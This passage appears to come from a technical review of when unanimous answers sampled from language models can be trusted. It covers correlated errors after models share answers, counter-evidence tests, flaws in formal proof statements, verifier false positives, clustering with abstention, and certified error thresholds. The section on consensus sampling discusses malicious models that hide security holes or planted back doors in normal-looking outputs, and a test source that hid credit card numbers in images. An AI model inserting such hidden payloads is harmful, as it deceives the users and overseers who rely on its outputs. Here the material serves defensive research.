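Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the success of voting in mathematics to verifiers that filter out wrong answers. But neither the panel nor ordinary self-consistency uses a verifier to choose its answer, so something else must account for much of the difference. The answer format may be one cause, because wrong answers to an open maths problem can differ from each other, while wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same. The prompts also differed. The panel worked through each problem in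 numbered steps, while the other models had to answer with a single word. The panel's models also came from four developers instead of three and were mostly larger.

### Agreement after models share answers or evidence

Two matching answers are weaker evidence if one model saw the other's answer before giving its own. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time, and when both are wrong, they give the same answer half the time. If they answer independently, a matching answer is right 92% of the time. If the second model copies the first model's answer in half of all cases, a matching answer is right only 78% of the time. If it always copies, a matching answer is right only 70% of the time, the same as the first model's answer alone.

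In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) measured this effect with a well-known puzzle. Players see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and decide which cards to turn over to test a rule about vowels and even numbers. The right choice is to turn over every visible vowel and odd number, but many people choose wrongly. Shao took 100 recorded discussions among people and replaced each participant with a copy of DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which started from that person's initial answer. Shao ran one version in which the copies could read each other's messages and another in which they could not.

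| Mode and condition | All agree | Agree and right | Agree and wrong | Wrong, of unanimous groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, messages hidden | 31.0% | 26.3% | 4.7% | 15% |
| Chat, messages visible | 87.0% | 55.0% | 32.0% | 37% |
| Reasoning, messages hidden | 91.0% | 91.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reasoning, messages visible | 100.0% | 88.3% | 11.7% | 12% |

In chat mode, discussion doubled the share of groups that agreed on the right answer, but it increased the share that agreed on a wrong one almost sevenfold. Discussion may therefore still help someone who wants more right answers, but agreement afterward is weaker evidence that the answer is right. In reasoning mode, discussion only did harm, because the separate copies almost always solved the puzzle without it.

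Shao also replaced the letters and numbers with ordinary words such as "maple" and "lantern", so that the models could not recognise the familiar answer. In reasoning mode, the groups still agreed 98.7% of the time, but 74.0% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. This test had no version with hidden messages, so the mistakes may have come from the model rather than from discussion. Every group also used copies of one model, and different models might resist each other's errors more. The medical system described earlier shows the same pattern, with a much higher error rate among answers that became unanimous only after several rounds.

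Even models that don't see each other's answers can lose some of their independence if they all receive the same documents, because misleading evidence can lead them to the same wrong answer. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 169 radiology questions, first without retrieved evidence and then with a report of it that was the same for every model. The reports raised the average share of models that were right from 74% to 81%, and the median share giving the most common answer from 85% to 97%. Agreement on a correct answer grew for 95 questions, and agreement on a wrong answer grew for 11. The share of questions that few models got right also rose slightly, from 9% to 11%.

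## Testing a unanimous answer and deciding whether to accept it

Once eight samples agree, more votes from the same model add little, so further evidence has to come from a different kind of test. It makes sense to start with the cheapest:

1. Reword the question, shuffle any answer options and sample again, comparing the content of the answers and not their letters.
2. Show the model evidence against its answer and see whether the answer changes.
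3. Look for an input or special case that would separate a wrong answer from a right one.
4. Run a verifier, if there is one.
5. Accept the answer or abstain, based on an error rate measured on similar questions.

Rewording and shuffling expose answers that depend on incidental details of the prompt. They do little to detect errors that persist across prompts, such as those GPT-4.1 repeated in Ding's data regardless of who wrote the prompt.

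### Presenting counter-evidence

In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang and colleagues challenged each unanimous medical answer with documents. The model wrote two to four search queries for evidence that might contradict the answer, and the system retrieved up to eight documents from its medical library. The model then answered eight more times with those documents in the prompt, along with a "devil's advocate" instruction to re-examine the answer but change it only if the evidence warranted it. An answer counted as flipped if it no longer won the vote.

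With Qwen3-8B, 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers flipped, depending on the benchmark, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. To find out what caused the flips, the researchers repeated the test on the 746 unanimous MedQA answers with parts of it changed:

| Instruction | Documents | Wrong answers that flipped | Right answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | counter-evidence | 14.0% | 4.2% |
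| Neutral | counter-evidence | 12.0% | 3.6% |
| Devil's advocate | unrelated | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Devil's advocate | none | 0% | 0% |

Asking this model to reconsider without giving it anything new to read flipped none of the 746 answers, so it was useless as a test. The documents' content changed the answers that flipped.

Even the full test left most wrong answers unchanged. On MedQA, it changed about 14 of the 100 wrong answers and 27 of the 646 right ones. Rejecting all 41 changed answers would lower the error rate among the remaining answers only from 13.4% to 12.2%.

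The same arithmetic applies to a rounder example. Suppose 150 of 1,000 unanimous answers are wrong, and a test flips 20% of the wrong answers and 4% of the right ones:

| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 150 | 850 | 1,000 | 15.0% |
| Flipped and rejected | 30 | 34 | 64 | 46.9% |
| Still standing | 120 | 816 | 936 | 12.8% |

The test is better at finding answers to check than at showing that the rest are correct. A person who reviews the 64 flipped answers will find 30 errors, while 64 unanimous answers picked at random would contain about ten. To bring the error rate of the remaining answers down to 5%, the test would have to flip 71% of the wrong answers while still flipping only 4% of the right ones.

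Flip rates also depend on the model. Llama-3.1-8B flipped much more often than Qwen3-8B, changing 54.2% of its wrong answers but also up to 28.3% of its right ones. A flip is therefore weaker evidence of an error in Llama-3.1-8B.

Counting how many of the eight new answers keep the original choice gives a finer score than checking for a flip, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.73. Wang and colleagues also measured whether the conclusions of the eight original explanations entail one another, on the theory that explanations based on real knowledge will describe the same mechanism. On MedQA, this entailment score reached an AUROC of only 0.59 alone and 0.69 when combined with the count. The challenge took a median of 114 seconds per question, compared with 72 seconds to generate the original answers.

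### Looking for a case that separates right from wrong

When all the sampled answers agree, there is no rival answer to compare them with, so someone has to supply one. If the answers are programs, a model can read the code and propose inputs on which a plausible alternative would behave differently, as the ProbeGen tool does for pairs of programs.

The missile-interceptor programs described earlier show what makes a good test case. Many of them shared a mistake about circles that ordinary triangles may never reveal, but three points almost in a line will. Such points fit inside the smallest circle around the two outer ones, so a program that requires a much larger circle is wrong, however many other programs give the same answer.

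The right answer to a test case has to be easier to establish than the answer to the original question. For a written answer, the test might be substituting a solution back into the equation, checking the units, or setting a variable to zero where the result is obvious.

### What a proof checker leaves unchecked

The strictest verifiers are proof checkers such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of its logic. Software bugs and deliberate tricks can still cause an invalid proof to be accepted. Lean's reference manual therefore recommends also checking any proof that may be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs, with a tool called comparator.

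The more common problem is that the formal statement does not match the question. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One plausible Lean version omits the requirement that the set is non-empty, which makes the statement false. Another states only that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as large. This is trivially true because the two points can be the same, so proving it does not show that the function attains a maximum. If a model misreads a question in every sample, it can also write its misreading into the formal statement and prove that statement.

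Trying to prove a second answer can expose a faulty formal statement. If a problem has only one right answer and Lean accepts proofs of two different ones, the formal statement must be wrong. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) applied this test to statements written by open-weight models. Lean accepted a proof of at least one answer for 46% of the statements, and proofs of two different answers for 5.4%. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the statements, the test flagged only 1.8% of the problems. The true rates of faulty statements could be higher than 5.4% and 1.8%, because the test misses any faulty statement that allows only a single, wrong answer.

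Repairing a statement until Lean accepts it does not guarantee that it means the right thing either. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Compilation* that feedback from Lean helped an agent write many more statements that compiled, but nearly half of that gain came from statements that failed a check of their meaning. Human engineers also have difficulty stating what they intend. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), the team that verified the seL4 operating-system kernel had to revise its specification extensively to match the intended behaviour.

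### Weak tests and the limits of resampling

Most questions have no proof checker. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that the usual verifiers measure a proxy for correctness, such as passing a finite set of tests, and that a wrong answer can still pass. Such an answer is called a *false positive*.

A common procedure is to keep sampling until an answer passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance that it returns a right answer. Suppose each sample is right with probability $p$, and the verifier accepts a right answer with probability $\tau$ and a wrong one with probability $f$. A sample is then both right and accepted with probability $a = \tau p$, and accepted at all with probability $s = \tau p + f(1-p)$. With up to $N$ samples, the chance of returning a right answer is

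$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, which does not change as $N$ grows. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 with more samples.

These results are for two invented questions, one medium and one hard, with $\tau = 0.95$ and $f = 0.05$. A sample is right 20% of the time on the medium question and 1% on the hard one. In the remaining cases, nothing passes.

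| Samples allowed | Medium: returns right | Medium: returns wrong | Hard: returns right | Hard: returns wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 60% | 13% | 4% | 22% |
| 20 | 82% | 17% | 11% | 59% |
| No limit | 83% | 17% | 16% | 84% |

On the hard question, going from 5 to 20 samples raises the share of right answers by 7 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 37. This is an improvement for someone who loses nothing from a wrong answer, but not for someone who would rather have no answer than a wrong one.

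Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested models of that time using HumanEval's original tests as the verifier and the much larger HumanEval+ tests as the truth. The share of false positives rose with the number of attempts, because models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts and later attempts went to the hard ones, where a wrong program was more likely to pass. When the harm from a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even if computation was free. When the harm was set high enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

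They also found that programs from weaker models were more likely to be wrong after passing. Iyengar's result seems to contradict this, since the share of wrong programs that passed the HumanEval tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Both can be true because a strong model writes few wrong programs. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 2% of its wrong programs pass. Then 15% of the programs that pass are wrong. For a strong model that is right 90% of the time, the figure is only 3%, even if 31% of its wrong programs pass. The strong model's mistakes are still harder to catch, so anyone who changes the model has to measure the verifier again.

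Language-model judges can make the same mistakes as each other, just as samples can. Iyengar examined eight judges' verdicts on answers from Llama-3.1-70B. On MATH-500, at least six of the eight accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. A majority vote over nine calls, each to a judge picked at random, accepted 53.4% of the wrong answers, compared with 50.7% for a single call. The majority vote also accepted slightly more of the right answers, and overall accuracy barely changed.

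On GPQA the extra calls helped, raising accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 candidate answers. Let $T_k$ and $F_k$ be the shares of right and wrong answers that a majority of $k$ calls accepts. For any one question, extra calls lower the share of accepted answers that are right exactly when

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}$$

that is, when the majority increases acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than acceptance of right ones. This happened on 61% of the MATH-500 questions and 14% of the GPQA questions.

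### Abstaining when the largest cluster is too small

Without a trusted verifier, the size of the largest cluster can decide whether to answer at all. Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, took 50 programs each from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku and grouped them by their outputs on generated inputs. Their method returns a program from the largest cluster if that cluster holds at least a set share of the 100 programs, and abstains otherwise. They report these results on 212 LiveCodeBench tasks:

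| Rule | Tasks solved | Error rate of returned programs |
|---|---|---|
| Return any one program | 35.1% | 65% |
| Always use the largest cluster | 50.9% | 49% |
| Threshold set for 2% errors | 36.8% | 2% |
| Threshold set for no errors | 15.6% | 0% |

The strictest threshold gives up more than two thirds of the tasks that the largest cluster would have solved, and its 0% error rate comes from only 33 tasks. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, 33 successes would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 8.7%. The researchers set the threshold on the same tasks, so the real uncertainty is larger.

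No wrong program came from a cluster with more than 57% of the samples. Each of the two models supplied half of the samples, so a cluster that large must include programs from both. The strictest threshold therefore also requires the two models to agree, and it may not hold for samples from a single model.

Wei and colleagues found that wrong programs from a single model often agree enough to exceed such a threshold. On easy LiveCodeBench problems where at least three of six programs were wrong, at least five shared the same wrong behaviour 31% of the time for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. With three programs from each model, the figure was 6%.

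Mixing models also improved decisions about when to abstain. At a threshold that accepts 5% of the wrong programs, Qwen3-8B alone accepted 40% of the right ones, and the pair accepted 72%. Qwen3-Coder-30B alone accepted 18% of the right programs when it accepted 5% of the wrong ones, and 36% when it accepted 10%. This near-exact doubling suggests that the numbers are interpolated because even unanimity, the strictest possible threshold, accepted more than 10% of the wrong programs.

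Functional clustering assumes that every input has one correct output and that the generated inputs reveal the differences that matter. Ravuri and Amarasinghe excluded seven tasks that allow several valid outputs. With those included, the method solved 31.1% of the tasks at the threshold for 2% errors. Their error bound, like the certificates for split votes, is about how often the model produces the winning behaviour, not whether that behaviour is right.

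On HumanEval, four wrong programs passed the 2% threshold, all because the model had misunderstood the task. Adding one clarifying sentence to each task description fixed all four, but a user would first have to notice the misunderstanding.

### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, address a harder case, in which some of the models may be malicious and their harmful outputs may look normal. A program with a hidden security hole is one example. Their algorithm uses the probabilities that $k$ models assign to an output, and it assumes that at least $s$ of the models are safe, without knowing which:

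1. Pick a model at random and draw an output from it.
2. Look up the probability that each of the $k$ models gives to that output.
3. Return the output with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest values divided by the average of all $k$.
4. Otherwise try again, and abstain after $R$ failed rounds.

Suppose there are three models and two of them are safe. If the three models give an output probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the algorithm returns it 90% of the time. If one model gives it 0.9 and the other two each give it 0.001, the algorithm returns it only 0.3% of the time, because an output that only one model is likely to produce is suspect.

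For any set of unsafe outputs, the algorithm returns one with probability at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models, where $R$ is the number of rounds. More rounds raise this bound but make abstention rarer. Suppose the two safe models overlap by 0.2, meaning that if we take the lower of their two probabilities for each output, the sum over all outputs is 0.2. The algorithm then abstains with probability at most $0.9^R$, which is 35% for 10 rounds and 1% for 44.

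The bound holds for any set of outputs, including wrong answers, but it is of little use for ordinary mistakes. If even the safest models are wrong 10% of the time, the bound for ten rounds is 100%. And if all the models tend to give the same wrong answer, their outputs overlap strongly and the algorithm returns that answer. The bound is useful when safe models almost never produce the harmful output, as with a planted back door.

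The method needs access to output probabilities as well as samples. For a reasoning model, the probability of an answer is a sum over every chain of thought that could lead to it, which cannot be calculated exactly in practice. Safe models may also overlap very little on long texts, because the same thing can be written in so many ways. The bound on abstention requires a majority of the models to be safe.

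Kalai and colleagues tried the algorithm on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in each image. The algorithm never returned a tampered image, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. They describe this as a simple check of the mechanism. The tampering source put all its probability on a single image, which made it easy to catch.

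### Setting a threshold from labelled cases

Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on what an error costs. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs $c$ and abstaining is worth 0, answering pays only when the chance of error is below

$$\frac{1}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, the limit on the chance of error is 20%. If it does 99 times as much, the limit is 1%. Wrong answers can do harm even when a professional makes the final decision. Wang and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which wrong suggestions from a language model lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points.

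To estimate the error rate, collect unanimous answers to questions like the ones the system will face, have someone establish the right answers, and count the errors. Only the unanimous cases need labels. No errors in 200 cases gives a 95% upper bound of $1 - 0.05^{1/200}$, or about 1.5%. A few errors raise the bound quickly:

| Errors in 200 unanimous cases | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
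| 0 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 5.2% |
| 10 | 8.3% |

Showing that the error rate is below 1% takes 299 cases without an error, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. The bound holds only for similar questions and for the same model, prompt and settings. Turning reasoning on or off can matter, since doing so reversed the meaning of one confidence signal in Althoubi's experiment.

Trying several thresholds on the same cases and keeping the best one also invalidates the bound. One remedy is to choose the threshold on half the cases and measure its error rate on the other half. Another is to test each threshold at a stricter significance level. With ten candidate thresholds, that level is 0.5% instead of 5%, and no errors in 200 cases then gives a bound of 2.6%.

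The certified abstention rule in *Unanimously Wrong* takes the second approach. It treats questions that were unanimous in the first round separately from those that became unanimous later, and always abstains on those that never did. It scores the first-round group by how well each answer survived the counter-evidence and how well its explanations supported one another. The rule then tries 20 cut-offs, from accepting the top 5% of the group to accepting all of it. If $n$ labelled questions score above a cut-off and $E$ of them are wrong, it calculates

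$$P\big(\text{Bin}(n, \alpha) \le E\big)$$

which is the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly the target $\alpha$. With 20 cut-offs in each of two groups, this chance has to be at most 0.05/40, or 0.125%. For a target of 15%, a cut-off that admits 100 labelled questions passes if no more than four are wrong. The rule uses the most generous cut-off that passes, and abstains on the whole group if none does.

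On MedQA, with a target error rate of 15%, the rule accepted 55% of the first-round unanimous answers on average, and 9.0% of those were wrong. This target was easy to meet because only 13.4% of all the first-round unanimous answers were wrong. The rule rejected so many answers partly because it had too few labelled questions to certify more. With 875 labelled questions, it accepted 89%. The larger set also made a 10% target possible for the first time. At that target, the rule accepted 22% of the answers, and 6.5% of those were wrong. Contrary to what Wang and colleagues write, this result shows that a group whose overall error rate exceeds the target can still get certified answers if the score picks out a part of the group with a lower error rate.

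The certificate assumes that, within each group, the labelled questions and the future ones are independent draws from the same distribution, so a hospital whose mix of patients changes has to calibrate again. The certificate holds even if the score is poor, but the rule then abstains more often. With 95% probability over the choice of labelled questions, the average error rate of accepted answers stays below the target, though this does not guarantee that any particular answer is correct. When the researchers pooled labelled questions from MedQA and MMLU-Pro, the rule certified nothing at any target they tried. They tested it only on multiple-choice questions and 8-billion-parameter models.

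### What to report

Anyone who publishes or relies on a rule for accepting unanimous answers should state:

- the model version, prompt, sampler settings, number of samples, equivalence rule and answer rate
- each test applied after the vote, with the shares of known right and known wrong answers that it rejected
- for a verifier, how often it accepts this model's wrong answers, and who checked that any formal statement matches the question
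- the number and source of the labelled unanimous cases, the errors among them and the upper bound
- how many thresholds were tried, and on which cases
- the share of questions answered, next to the error rate of those answers
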